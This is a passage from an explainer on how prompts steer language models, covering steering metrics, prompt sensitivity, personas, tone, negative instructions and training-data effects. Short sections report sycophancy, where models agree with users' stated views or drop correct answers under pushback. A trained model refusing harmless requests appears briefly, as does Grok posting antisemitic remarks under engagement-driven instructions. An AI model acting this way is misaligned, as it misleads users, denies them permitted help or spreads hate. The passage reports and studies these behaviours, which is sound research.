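- *Miscalibration* is the size of the first part divided by the distance the user asked for, ‖z\* − z₀‖.
- *Orthogonality* is the size of the second part divided by the distance the text actually moved, ‖ẑ − z₀‖.

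Lower is better for both, although "orthogonality" may sound like a virtue.

Suppose the careers service has a description of a nurse's day that scores 0.5 for length and 0.5 for formality. It asks for a longer version, aiming for a length score of 0.8 and no change in formality. The model returns a text that scores 0.7 on both. The service asked for a move of (0.3, 0) and got one of (0.2, 0.2), which leaves a gap of (0.1, −0.2). The steering error is the size of that gap, √(0.1² + 0.2²), or 0.22. Length rose by 0.1 less than the 0.3 requested, so miscalibration is 0.1/0.3, or 0.33. Formality rose by 0.2 and the total movement was 0.28, so orthogonality is 0.2/0.28, or 0.71.

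| Length and formality of the output | Steering error | Miscalibration | Orthogonality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 and 0.7 | 0.22 | 0.33 | 0.71 |
| 0.6 and 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.67 | 0 |
| 0.8 and 0.7 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.55 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 (an exact copy) | 0.30 | 1 | 0 |

The second and third outputs have the same steering error, but one is too short and the other is too formal, which a single score would not show. Orthogonality is also the sine of the angle between the requested change and the actual one, so the 0.71 in the first row means that the two changes were 45 degrees apart.

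For the main experiment, Chang and colleagues took 64 passages from news articles, Reddit posts, novels and film synopses, and set 32 goals for each. They used simple formulas to score every text for reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary and length. Each goal was to change three of these four features. The prompt named the changes, using "slightly" for small ones and "much" for large ones.

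The largest model in the main test, Llama-3.3-70B, had a median steering error of 0.452, compared with 0.770 for choosing the level of each feature at random. GPT-4.1 did a little better than Llama, at 0.429. The prompts clearly worked, but the typical result was still far from the goal.

Larger models had less miscalibration, with the median falling from 0.667 in Llama-3.1-8B to 0.455 in the 70B version. Some miscalibration is hard to avoid, because "slightly" is not an exact amount. Orthogonality, the other kind of error, hardly improved with size. The lowest median was 0.718, from Llama-3.3-70B, so by the sine rule at least half of that model's rewrites were 46 degrees or more away from the requested direction.

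Chang and colleagues looked for a pattern in these side effects. When they asked Llama-3.3-70B to make a text harder to read, without mentioning formality, the text usually became more formal too. This is expected if a prompt works as evidence about a type of document, since hard-to-read documents are often formal.

Someone who asks for a more difficult text may expect it to sound more formal, so some of what the measure counts as error may not be a failure, since it includes any change the user did not mention. Chang and colleagues also compared prompts that explicitly asked for changes in both difficulty and formality. The median error was 0.404 when the prompt asked for a text that was harder to read and more formal, or easier and less formal. It rose to 0.535 when the prompt asked for difficulty and formality to move in opposite directions, even though the user had specified both changes.

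Better prompts did not solve the problem. The team tried several on Llama-3.1-8B, including instructions on how to change each feature, a request to explain the edits first, and a warning not to change anything else. The best of them cut median miscalibration from 0.667 to 0.444, but orthogonality stayed high. Generating several answers and keeping the best one worked better. With four tries, the small Llama model reached an error of 0.404, lower than GPT-4.1's error with one. The model could evidently write better answers but rarely did. Further tries soon took much more compute for little gain, since doubling their number never cut the error by more than 0.031. The method also needs a way to score each answer, which is easy for length and much harder for fairness.

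Chang and colleagues then trained the small model with rewards, using only reading difficulty and formality. Its mean steering error fell from 0.300 to 0.119, while mean orthogonality stayed about the same, at 0.147 before and 0.160 after. The 0.147 makes the untrained model look better than it was, because the model had returned the text unchanged in 13% of cases, which produces no side effects. When the team rewarded only low orthogonality, the model learned to avoid side effects almost completely, but its miscalibration rose from 0.986 to 1.463. A developer who tests prompts only for side effects could likewise choose one with high miscalibration.

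### What a model can write and what a user can get

The proof by Wolf and colleagues that a suitable prompt exists says nothing about whether a person would find it. Vafa, Bentley and colleagues (2025), in *What's Producible May Not Be Reachable*, separate these two questions. Suppose a user could rate every possible text. Let R be the rating of the best text of all, Rₘ the rating of the best text the model can produce, and Rᵤ the rating of the text the user ends up with. Then

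R − Rᵤ = (R − Rₘ) + (Rₘ − Rᵤ)

The first bracket is the *producibility gap*, which comes from the model's limits, and the second is the *steerability gap*, which comes from the user's failure to get the best the model can do. Most tests mix the two. Vafa and colleagues isolated the steerability gap by having a model produce a text and then asking people to get the same model to write it again. Since the model had already written the text, the producibility gap was zero.

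In the language-model version, a model first rewrote a news headline in a particular style. A participant then saw both headlines and had five attempts to prompt the model into producing the rewritten one, the target. Participants could use words from the original in their prompts but not words from the target, because otherwise they could have told the model what to write. The study covered five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with 62 participants and 118 target headlines.

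A separate group of people rated how satisfied they would be to get the participant's headline when they wanted the target, and they chose "very satisfied" 17% of the time. Practice didn't clearly help, since raters judged the fifth attempt closer to the target than the first about half the time, which is what chance would give.

This is a hard test. "Very satisfied" was the top of a four-point scale, so the other 83% includes headlines that raters found fairly good. The ban on words from the target also rules out the most natural approach for someone who already knows the wording they want. Most people who ask for a headline would accept many different ones, but the 17% applies to a user who has one particular text in mind and has to describe it without using its words.

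The lack of improvement matters more for ordinary users, because most of them respond to a disappointing answer by rewriting the prompt. Vafa and colleagues studied this more closely with image generators and found that the fifth attempt was better than the first 62% of the time. They also had a language model reword each participant's first prompt without seeing the target image or any of the generated images. Given the same number of attempts, these blind rewrites achieved 52% of the improvement that people made between their first and best images, so about half of what looked like learning could have come from having more chances.

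### What the measures leave out

None of these measures was designed to detect the faults that matter most to the careers service. A formula that counts the words in a description of a nurse doesn't detect whether the description relies on a stereotype. Yes-or-no questions are easy to score, but they may be a poor guide to what a model writes when it can answer freely. Miehling and colleagues asked Llama-3-8B-Instruct an open question about whether it often started arguments. Without steering, the model replied that it was a digital assistant and had no personal interactions. After it was given one disagreeable principle, it said that it loved to "stir the pot". A yes-or-no question would have forced the unsteered model to take a side, which it did not do in free text.

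People can judge free text, but they are slow and expensive. Vafa and colleagues needed 70 raters and 2,030 ratings for 118 headlines. Many researchers therefore use a second language model as the judge. Miehling and colleagues, for example, had GPT-4o rank a few answers for agreeableness. They warn that a judge model has its own biases, which are hard to separate from what it is judging. The judge also works from a prompt, so rewording its instructions could change a steerability score even if the outputs stayed the same.

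The scores for amounts and side effects also come from older models. The newest models Chang and colleagues tested were GPT-4.1, o3-mini and Qwen3, and the language models in the headline study date from 2024. The two 2026 studies of agents are more current, but they counted choices between two conclusions or two methods, so they can't show whether newer models have fewer side effects when rewriting a page of text.

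Most of these tests also used a single prompt and scored a single reply, whereas people often correct a model over several turns. Each score depends on both the model and the researchers' wording, so another prompt with the same meaning might have produced a different score.

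## Why the same instruction works in one prompt and fails in another

*Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (2026) offers a mathematical account of why prompts with the same meaning can produce different outputs. It treats the model as a function and applies a Taylor expansion, a standard way to estimate how much a function's output changes when its input changes a little. The simplest version is

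f(x′) ≈ f(x) + f′(x) · (x′ − x)

Here x and x′ are the numbers that represent the two prompts inside the model, and f′(x) is the slope of the function. Rewording a request changes those numbers, and the output stays the same only if the slope in the direction of that change is close to zero. Two prompts can have the same meaning without meeting this condition. Training can flatten the slope for the rewordings it covers, but users will always think of others.

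### The order of the examples

Much of the early evidence came from few-shot prompts. In *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them*, Lu and colleagues (2022) kept the examples the same and changed only their order. Some orders gave accuracy close to the best published results, while others did little better than guessing. An order that worked well for one model didn't reliably work well for another.

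*Calibrate Before Use* (Zhao et al., 2021) had already described three biases that could produce such swings. A model tends to repeat the label that appears most often in the examples (*majority-label bias*) and the labels that appear near the end of the prompt (*recency bias*). It also tends to produce words that were frequent in its pretraining data (*common-token bias*), so it answers "United States" too often and "Saint Lucia" too rarely. The eight animals that Liu labelled "cat" are an extreme case of majority-label bias, and common-token bias is the observable effect of a strong prior.

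Their remedy, *contextual calibration*, measures the bias and divides it out. The user first runs the prompt with a meaningless input such as "N/A" where the real text would go. Any preference the model shows must then come from the prompt or from pretraining. *Yuan 1.0* (2021), which introduced a Chinese model with 245 billion weights, gives a similar correction as a formula. The user picks the label with the highest value of

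p(label | prompt with the real text) / p(label | prompt with "N/A")

Suppose a model gives "positive" a probability of 0.70 when the input is "N/A" and 0.60 when the input is a real film review. Its uncorrected answer for the review is "positive", although the review raised the probability of "negative" from 0.30 to 0.40. Dividing each label's probability for the review by its probability for "N/A" gives 0.86 for "positive" and 1.33 for "negative", so the corrected answer is "negative".

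The correction needs a short list of possible answers and access to their probabilities. A job description has no such list, so the careers service could only vary the order of its samples and check whether the descriptions change. The problem also persisted after GPT-3. Kossen and colleagues found in 2023 that later examples still had more influence.

### Layout, and a dispute about scoring

According to the review *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026), *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar et al., 2023) kept the wording of prompts fixed and varied their separators, capitalization and spacing. None of these changes should affect the answer, but LLaMA-2-13B's accuracy on the same task differed by up to 76 points between layouts. Mizrahi and colleagues reworded the instructions for 20 models and 39 tasks, and found that paraphrases changed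 which model scored highest. In another test the review describes, Llama-2-70B-chat scored 45 points lower with its worst prompt than with its best.

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, suspected that scoring contributes to the differences in results between prompts. Many tests either count the listed option that the model gives the highest probability as its choice, or search the output for an exact string. A model that writes a correct answer in an unexpected form then gets no credit, and changing the template can change the form.

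Hua and colleagues put questions from six tests to seven models, using twelve templates. On ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, Gemma-2's accuracy under the rigid scoring method ranged from 25% to 90% across templates, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When another language model compared the answers with the correct ones, the standard deviation was half a point. The rankings of four open models also became more consistent across templates, with their average correlation rising from 0.30 to 0.92. On a set of mathematics problems, where the scoring program already recognised equivalent expressions, the two methods agreed and both showed little sensitivity to the template.

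This is strong evidence that rigid scoring exaggerated the problem, but a change of template can still change an individual answer. Human annotators marked 50 questions from each test under all twelve templates, and 27% of the questions were answered correctly under some templates and incorrectly under others. For the hardest science questions, it was 48%. The models always output the most probable token, so the templates caused these changes. The average stayed steady because gains on some questions cancelled losses on others. People can therefore rely on that average to compare models, but not when they need a particular answer to be correct.

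*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) tested more recent models with a wider range of changes. The changes were typos and stray spaces, padding with quotation marks and line breaks, added personas or emotional phrases, and paraphrases of the questions by GPT-4o. The table shows how many percentage points accuracy fell under the most damaging version of each kind of change, averaged over six multiple-choice tests.

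| Model | Typos and word changes | Padding | Added material | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5 (minimal reasoning) | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

Typos hurt every model, large or small. Paraphrases did little harm except to GPT-5. This is roughly what Hua and colleagues would predict, but GPT-4o's rewording may also have made the questions easier to read. These losses are larger than a typical user would see because they were measured on the worst version. Asking Claude Opus 4.5 to reason step by step made it more accurate but barely more robust. Its loss under the most damaging word changes fell from 2.8 points to 2.4.

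Romanou and colleagues also asked how much of a model's success or failure depends on the question and how much on the wording. They split the variance of its right and wrong answers into two parts:

total variance = variance between questions + average variance within a question

A model can score 50% by getting the same half of the questions right under every wording, or by getting every question right under half of the wordings. The variance is all between questions in the first case and all within questions in the second. Wording accounted for roughly half of the variance in most of the open models and more than a quarter in GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. These shares are upper limits, because each model answered each version only once, so any chance variation counts as an effect of wording.

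*Brittlebench* doesn't settle the dispute. It asked models for the letter of an option, so some of the losses it measured could still be formatting failures of the kind Hua and colleagues described. But a misspelt question can also be harder to understand, and better scoring wouldn't fix that.

A judge model can itself be sensitive to its prompt, and *JudgeSense* (2026) studies how sensitive. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini preferred the same answer under two judge prompts with the same meaning on eight questions out of ten, and GPT-4.1-mini did so on seven. *AgentJudgeBench* (2026) reports that the format of the judge's prompt moved scores by more than 5 points for one pairing of judge and model, but slightly in the opposite direction on hard tasks. These judges had to decide more than whether an answer matched a known correct one. For that simpler task, Hua and colleagues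 compared their judge with people and found close agreement.

Rewording a prompt does not always change a model's choices. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) reports on questions about what to deal with first, such as a dog in a waterproof coat or an unframed watercolour when it starts to rain. Across 262 paraphrased prompts, four models showed no reliable shift in how often they put the living subject first. Two judge models had screened every paraphrase, so the result applies to careful rewording, not to prompts typed in a hurry. However, *Prompt-Robust Language Models* (2026) summarises earlier work as finding that instruction training raises models' average performance but leaves most of their sensitivity to wording in place.

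### Roles and tone

One of the most common pieces of prompting advice is to tell the model that it is an expert. Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026), in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, tested this with twelve roles and six fairly small open models. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, accuracy fell from 71.6% with no role to 68.0% with a very short one and 66.3% with a long one. Roles helped on other tasks. A "safety monitor" role raised the refusal rate for harmful requests in one test from 53.2% to 70.9%, and long roles improved scores on information extraction and writing.

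Hu and colleagues suggest that giving a model a role strengthens what it learned in post-training, such as tone, layout and refusal, but interferes with recalling facts from pretraining. They did not examine the model's internals to test this, but one of their results supports part of it. Some of the models were trained on a larger model's step-by-step answers, mostly on reasoning, code and science. Any role improved these models' scores in those areas, whether or not its expertise matched the question, so the extra text seems to have mattered more than the identity it described.

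A role can also improve one quality of an answer while making another worse. *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?* (2026) covers 1,140 open-ended questions and 38 expert roles, and reports that roles made answers deeper but less clear. They helped most with requests for advice and in fields such as medicine and psychology. For the careers service, a role might well give descriptions a professional manner, but it would be a poor way to make them accurate.

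Advice about tone has even less evidence to support it. In *Prompting Science Report 1*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o 198 very hard science questions, 100 times for each wording. "Please answer the following question" and "I order you to answer the following question" produced nearly the same overall results, but results on individual questions could differ widely. One wording scored 61 points higher on one question, and the other scored 63 points higher on another. Nobody could have predicted which wording would do better on a given question, so the finding doesn't help anyone write a prompt.

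A line specifying the answer's format had a more consistent effect. When Meincke and colleagues removed it, the share of questions that GPT-4o got right on all 100 attempts fell by 8.6 points. The share it got right on most attempts hardly changed, so the line made GPT-4o more consistent on questions it could already usually answer.

In *Mind Your Tone*, Dobariya and Kumar (2026) retested their finding from a year earlier that rude prompts did better than polite ones on GPT-4o, scoring 84.8% to 80.8% on 50 questions. When they reran the same questions in February 2026, the scores were 82.6% and 82.2%. They then tested 570 MMLU questions and added two extreme tones, gushing flattery and threats to destroy the model.

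| Model | Neutral | Very polite | Very rude | Flattering | Threatening |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 81.3% | 81.0% | 81.2% | 80.8% | 79.3% |
| GPT-5-nano | 82.4% | 80.3% | 78.0% | 78.1% | 71.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 89.4% | 90.0% | 90.0% | 89.8% | 90.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 70.9% | 72.6% | 67.0% | 60.5% | 64.2% |

Threats lowered GPT-5-nano's score by 11 points and raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's by about one. For most of the models, the statistical tests compared ten runs on the same questions, so they show that the differences recur on those questions, but not that they would appear on new ones. Even so, no tone helped all four models, and a plain question always scored close to the best tone.

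### Opinions stated before the question

*Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to tell users what they seem to want to hear. In *Ask Don't Tell*, a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, Dubois, Ududec and colleagues (2026) measured how much it depends on phrasing. They wrote 40 questions with no clear answer, such as whether al dente pasta is preferable to soft pasta, and turned each into statements with the same content. Some were bare assertions, some began with "I believe" or "I am convinced", and others attributed the view to "the user".

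GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered all 440 versions. Two judge models scored the answers from 0 to 15 for sycophancy, which included flattery, excessive agreement and similar faults. Answers to questions showed almost no sycophancy, and answers to statements scored higher by 24% of the scale. Sycophancy was higher when a statement was phrased as a conviction than as a belief, higher for a belief than for a bare assertion, and higher in the first person than in the third.

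*This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (Parikh, 2026) complicates the finding about certainty. Parikh asked 106 models to approve one of two reasonable options, such as a name for a cat, and to reply only yes or no. Each model got a neutral version of the question, a confident one ending in "right?" and a tentative one ending in "maybe?". The table gives the average share of replies that agreed.

| Wording of the neutral question | Neutral | "…, right?" | "…, maybe?" |
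|---|---|---|---|
| "Is Luna the better choice?" | 48% | 41% | 68% |
| The same, after naming both options | 31% | 29% | 59% |
| "Should I go with Luna?" | 71% | 54% | 75% |

In every row, the models agreed more with the user who sounded less sure, the opposite of what Dubois and colleagues found. Part of the gap may come from meaning, because "Luna is the better choice, maybe?" can be read as asking only whether Luna might be better. Newer models also tended to resist "right?", where older ones had gone along with it. Yet when the user wrote "I've settled on Luna. Is it the better choice?", agreement rose by 24 points on average, and it rose in 105 of the 106 models. GPT-5.6-Luna agreed 28 points less often when the question ended in "right?" and 48 points more often after "I've settled on it".

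Parikh concludes that the newer models react to the form of the request and have not learned to discount leading questions in general. Training against one phrasing would produce this pattern, though the experiment can't confirm that this was the cause. The table also shows that the effect of "right?" is either −1 or −17 points (from unrounded averages), depending on which neutral question it is measured against.

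Post-training contributes to this. In four open models whose developers published intermediate versions, the base model agreed about equally often whether the prompt used "right?" or "maybe?", and a gap appeared only after post-training. Agreement with a stated preference also grew. In one of the models, a single stage of training on preferred answers raised the effect from 19 points to 42.

In both experiments, which used quite different methods, models agreed more with users who stated a preference. Whether greater certainty adds to this effect depends on how the user expresses it. Both experiments used single, artificial messages with no correct answer. Similar changes in framing can alter scores on bias tests, and so can affect which prompt a developer chooses based on such a test.

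### Telling a model what not to write

A ban has to name the thing it forbids. For a base model, "Do not mention the nurse's sex" is evidence that the document discusses the nurse's sex, which makes a mention more likely. Post-training has the opposite effect because it trains an assistant to treat the sentence as an order.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model would mention the nurse's sex in 1% of answers without any instruction. If a ban is added, naming the subject multiplies the odds of a mention by five, and the order not to mention it divides them by twenty, so the odds fall to a quarter of what they were. In a model that follows instructions less reliably, the order might only halve the odds, and the ban would then make a mention about two and a half times as likely. A ban is therefore riskiest when the fault is rare to begin with and the model is weak at following instructions.

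In *Can Large Language Models Truly Understand Prompts?*, Jang, Ye and Seo (2022) gave models instructions with the meaning reversed, such as a request for a wrong answer instead of a right one. The larger models did worse on these than the smaller ones. This is better evidence that the models had difficulty with negation than that telling a model not to do something backfires, and these models were much less capable than current assistants.

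Dubois and colleagues found that telling newer models not to be sycophantic reduced sycophancy in their replies to statements. The score fell from 1.13 to 0.51 on the scale of the study's statistical model, where lower is better. Telling the models to turn the statement into a question before answering brought the score down to 0.16, and having a separate model do the rewriting brought it to −0.55. In its summary of the paper, the UK AI Security Institute recommends that developers put the rewriting instruction in the system prompt.

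So the ban helped, but a positive instruction that didn't mention the fault helped more. This is consistent with Anthropic's advice to say what the model should do. "Refer to the nurse as 'they' throughout" gives the model a word to use, while a ban on mentioning the nurse's sex leaves it to find an alternative.

### When two instructions conflict

If a developer's system prompt asks for short answers and a user asks for a long one, only the model's training can give the system prompt priority.

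In *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024), Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on examples in which instructions from different sources agreed or conflicted. The model learned to follow a lower-ranked instruction only when it was compatible with the higher-ranked ones. It became much more resistant to attempts to override the system prompt, including kinds it had not been trained on, but it also refused some harmless requests.

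*Control Illusion* (Geng and colleagues, 2025) covers simpler conflicts, in which the system prompt and the user's message specified incompatible formats that a program could check. The six models tested did not reliably follow the system prompt over the user. They often tended towards one of the two formats, whether it came from the system prompt or the user. A developer who tests only system prompts that specify the format the model already tends to produce would wrongly conclude that the system prompt overrides the user.

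Hu and colleagues moved an expert role between the system prompt and the user's message. The change mattered for Llama, whose training made heavy use of system prompts, but made little difference for Qwen and Mixtral. The same words in the same place can therefore influence one model more than another. Developers who need a guarantee have to enforce it outside the model, because a prompt is not a security boundary.

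### Instructions that fade

A system prompt that works on the first message may stop working later. In *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, Li and colleagues (2024) gave chatbots a persona and had them converse. LLaMA-2-chat-70B and GPT-3.5 drifted noticeably from their personas within eight rounds. Li's team connected the drift to attention. The attention weights across the earlier text always add up to one, and the weight on the system prompt tended to fall as the conversation went on. A 200-token system prompt is half of a 400-token conversation but 2% of a 10,000-token one.

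The Bayesian account suggests another cause. The model's own replies become part of the prompt and act as examples of how this assistant writes. If it slips once and calls the nurse "she", that reply is evidence that this assistant writes "she", and it is more recent than the instruction.

Models also tend to do worse when a request is spread over several messages. In *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban and colleagues (2025) took complete instructions and revealed them to 15 models one piece at a time. Average performance across six kinds of task was 39% lower than when the models received everything at once. Most of the loss came from inconsistency between runs. Models tended to guess at missing details early and then build on those guesses. A user can often avoid this by starting a new conversation with all the requirements in one message.

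*Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) cites a 2024 finding that the follow-up "Are you sure?" can lead models to reverse correct answers. The experiments from 2024 and 2025 used models that their developers have since replaced, so the size of these effects in current models is uncertain.

### Grok in July 2025

Several of these problems occurred together in Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X. The Verge and other news organisations reported in early July 2025 that xAI had added a line to Grok's published system prompt instructing it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims so long as they were well substantiated. On 8 July Grok's account posted antisemitic remarks, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI deleted posts and removed the line.

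In a statement on 12 July, xAI apologised and gave a somewhat different cause. It blamed an update to code that fed instructions to the bot on X, and said the underlying language model was not at fault. According to xAI, the update was live for 16 hours and brought back old instructions for Grok to be blunt and unafraid of offending politically correct people, to match the tone and language of the post it was answering, and to reply like a human and keep the exchange engaging.

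xAI said these lines had led Grok to put engagement ahead of its other values in some circumstances, and to echo extremist views already present in a thread. That is a plausible account. An instruction to match the tone of a post makes the post's author a co-writer of the prompt, and in a hateful thread every earlier message becomes an example to continue. The order to be engaging then competed with whatever else told Grok to behave decently.

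Outsiders could not check the explanation, because only xAI could run the same model with each line removed in turn. The same instructions would presumably have produced harmless banter under a post about football, so a developer who tested them only on such posts would have seen nothing wrong.

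## Why the effect of a prompt depends on the training data

There is good evidence that the effect of a prompt depends on the model's training data. It is less clear that users have to know that data to get reliable results. The claim that they do comes from the difficulty of testing the data's effect. A developer can take lines out of a system prompt one at a time and see what changes, but few developers can do this with training data, since most companies keep it private.

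### Two kinds of document that fit the same examples

The worked example of the careers service divided text into two types, descriptions that never give the worker's sex, with a prior probability of 2%, and everything else. Suppose there is also a rival type that the service hasn't thought of: web pages that avoid "he" and "she" for most jobs but call nurses "she". Its prior is 10% (all the numbers in this example are invented).

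The service's samples describe a pilot, a cook and a teacher. They fit the wanted type and the rival equally well, so each sample multiplies the weight of both by the same amount, and the ratio between them never changes:

p(wanted | x) / p(rival | x) = p(wanted) / p(rival) = 2/10

If each sample is three times as likely under these two types as under everything else, the probabilities develop as follows.

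| Samples in the prompt | Wanted type | Rival type | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 10% | 88% |
| 4 | 15.3% | 76.4% | 8.3% |
| 8 | 16.6% | 83.2% | 0.1% |
| No limit | 16.7% | 83.3% | 0 |

The probability of the wanted type cannot exceed one sixth, however many samples the service adds. Without the rival, four samples were enough to raise it to 62%. Assume again that an answer avoids "he" and "she" 95% of the time under the wanted type and 30% under any other. The chance of a good description of a nurse then levels off at about 41%.

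A different sample would solve the problem. Suppose the service adds a description of a midwife that doesn't give the midwife's sex, and that such a text is ten times as likely under the wanted type as under the rival. Adding it to the first four samples raises the probability of the wanted type from 15% to 59%, and adding a second such sample raises it to 90%. But the service would think of writing about midwives only if it suspected that the rival existed. Someone who had read the training data might know this, but anyone else would see only that a prompt with eight good examples still didn't work.

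With an assistant, an instruction to call the nurse "they" would probably rule out this rival. The instruction wouldn't rule out a rival that differs in a way it doesn't mention, such as recruitment pages that never give anyone's sex but leave out night shifts and low pay.

### Rare words and rare tasks

The example assumes that the model's priors follow the training data. Researchers can check this when a model's developer has published the data. *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning* (Razeghi, Logan and colleagues, 2022) tested GPT-J-6B, a model with 6 billion weights trained on the Pile, a public collection of English text. The researchers counted how often each number occurred in the Pile, then asked the model to multiply numbers, with a few solved examples in the prompt. With two examples, accuracy was 77.6 percentage points higher for the most frequent tenth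 of the numbers than for the least frequent tenth, although even the least frequent numbers occurred millions of times.

More examples did little to close the accuracy gap between frequent and rare numbers, which was still 73.3 points with sixteen examples. A harder version of the task replaced the multiplication sign with "#", so the model had to work out the operation from the examples. Accuracy rose from 3.1% with two examples to 11.0% with sixteen, but the gap grew from 14.1 to 39.6 points, so the extra examples helped mostly with numbers that were common in the training data.

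These are correlations, and small or round numbers are both more common and easier to multiply. Later work has used simpler tasks and tighter controls. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) cites a 2025 experiment by Niu and colleagues in which models only had to copy a sequence of tokens from the prompt. The models copied rare tokens less accurately, although copying doesn't require knowing what the tokens mean.

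Kim, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data*, trained models from scratch on four different collections of text, keeping the rest of the training the same. They measured how well the words in each collection matched those in a test with

UCE = −Σ Q(w) · log P(w)

where Q(w) is the share of the test's words that are the word w, P(w) is its share of the training text, and the sum runs over all the words in the test. A low value means that the words the test uses are also common in the training text. On all ten tests, models did better when this value was lower. Kim's team then selected documents from one collection to match seven tests, and trained each model on the same amount of text. Accuracy on those tests rose by about 14 points for each bit by which the value fell, while accuracy on four other tests showed no trend. Documents that share a test's words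 tend to share its subjects too, so the experiment can't show that the words themselves made the difference. It does show that the choice of training text did.

In *Why Larger Models Learn More*, Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) invented tasks that were unlikely to occur in normal text, so that they could change a task's frequency and nothing else. One task was to compare two arbitrary tokens according to a hidden order. They added examples of these tasks to the pretraining data of OLMo models, whose data is public, at rates from about a thousand per training batch to one every ten batches. The models learned the more frequent tasks first, and only the larger models learned the rare ones.

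A simplified model in the same paper suggests why. Suppose a network has room for N features, where a feature is something it can represent about its input. After training it keeps the N features with the highest value of

u = π · λ

where π is the share of the training data that the task makes up and λ is how much the feature helps with that task. To win a place, a feature for a task that makes up 0.1% of the data has to help a hundred times as much as one for a task that makes up 10%. The experiments also showed smaller networks learning a little from each instance of a rare task, then losing it again as training on common tasks overwrote it.

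Two models trained on the same text can respond differently to the same prompt because one of them never retained the kind of text the prompt calls for. But the largest model Huang and colleagues trained had 4 billion weights, and much larger models should retain far more. Merely uncommon requests are probably less of a problem for users of current commercial models than these experiments suggest.

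### Improbable answers

The correct answer to a common request can be an unlikely piece of text. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) tested separately how results depend on how common the request is and how likely the answer is. One task was to decode a cipher that shifts every letter along the alphabet. A shift of 13 places is over a hundred times as common online as a shift of 12. GPT-4 correctly decoded "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" from a shift of 13, but when the same sentence was encoded with a shift of 12, it produced "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet". On Pig Latin, a children's word game, it scored 42% with the usual rules and 23% with a rare variant.

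GPT-4 also decoded more messages correctly when the hidden text was a likely sequence of words (51%) than when it was an unlikely one (13%). As the apocalypse sentence illustrates, this kind of wrong answer is fluent, so a reader who doesn't know the right one has no reason to doubt it.

A year later, *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) repeated some of the team's tests on o1-preview, an early OpenAI model trained to reason step by step before answering. The model scored similarly on the common and rare versions of each task. For example, it correctly formed acronyms from the first letters of words 100% of the time and from the second letters 99.9% of the time. A gap appeared when the team made two of the tasks harder, and o1-preview used far more tokens on some rare versions even when it got them right. The probability of the answer still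 had a large effect, with accuracy on the cipher ranging from 47% for the least likely messages to 92% for the most likely.

OpenAI has long since replaced o1-preview, and current models may solve all of these puzzles. Still, the comparison suggests that training for reasoning helps more with unusual requests than with unusual answers. The careers service makes an ordinary request, for a job description, but wants wording that few job descriptions use. The cipher results are only a loose guide to this task because it has no single correct answer.

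### Prompts that sound familiar

Gonen, Iyer and colleagues (2022) proposed in *Demystifying Prompts in Language Models via Perplexity Estimation* that prompts work better when they resemble text the model has seen often. To test this, they first searched the training data of OPT, an open model from Meta, for 108 prompts that asked for the topic of a news article. Only nine appeared word for word, too few to test the proposal.

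They turned to *perplexity*, which measures how unexpected a text is to a model. For a prompt of n tokens it is

perplexity = [p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · … · p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)]^(−1/n)

A perplexity of 20 means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing each token from 20 equally likely ones. On the news task, the largest OPT model was right 40.9% of the time when asked "What is this piece of news regarding?" and 71.2% of the time when asked for "the most accurate label". Across all the prompts for this task, the correlation between perplexity and accuracy was −0.77, so more familiar prompts generally did better. On film reviews it was 0.14, a weak correlation in the opposite direction. Choosing prompts by low perplexity improved average accuracy by about two percentage points.

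That is a modest gain, and the models were base models from 2022. The method is interesting mainly because the user doesn't need to see any training data. The user needs only the probabilities the model gives to the prompt, though many commercial services don't return them.

### Combinations the data does not contain

*Pretraining Data Mixtures Enable Narrow Model Selection Capabilities in Transformer Models* (Yadlowsky, Doshi and Tripuraneni, 2023) examines what happens when the examples in a prompt fit no type of data in the training set. It describes a small transformer trained on points from straight lines and sine waves instead of language. Given a few points from a new line or wave, the model predicted further points well, so it was evidently using the examples to identify the type of function. The researchers then gave it points from the sum of the two, a line with a wave running along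 it. Its predictions were reasonable when the sum was nearly a pure line or a pure wave, but erratic when both contributed substantially, even though the model could handle each separately.

Language models train on a very wide mixture of data, and the private-message experiment by Kossen and colleagues showed that they can learn something from examples that appear in no training data. But people ask them for unusual combinations. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Biases in Persona-Steered Generation* (2024), Liu, Diab and Fried asked models to write in the voice of a person with a given background and opinion. Some pairings were typical according to opinion surveys, and others were *incongruous*, meaning that the background makes the opinion less likely, as with a political liberal who wants more military spending.

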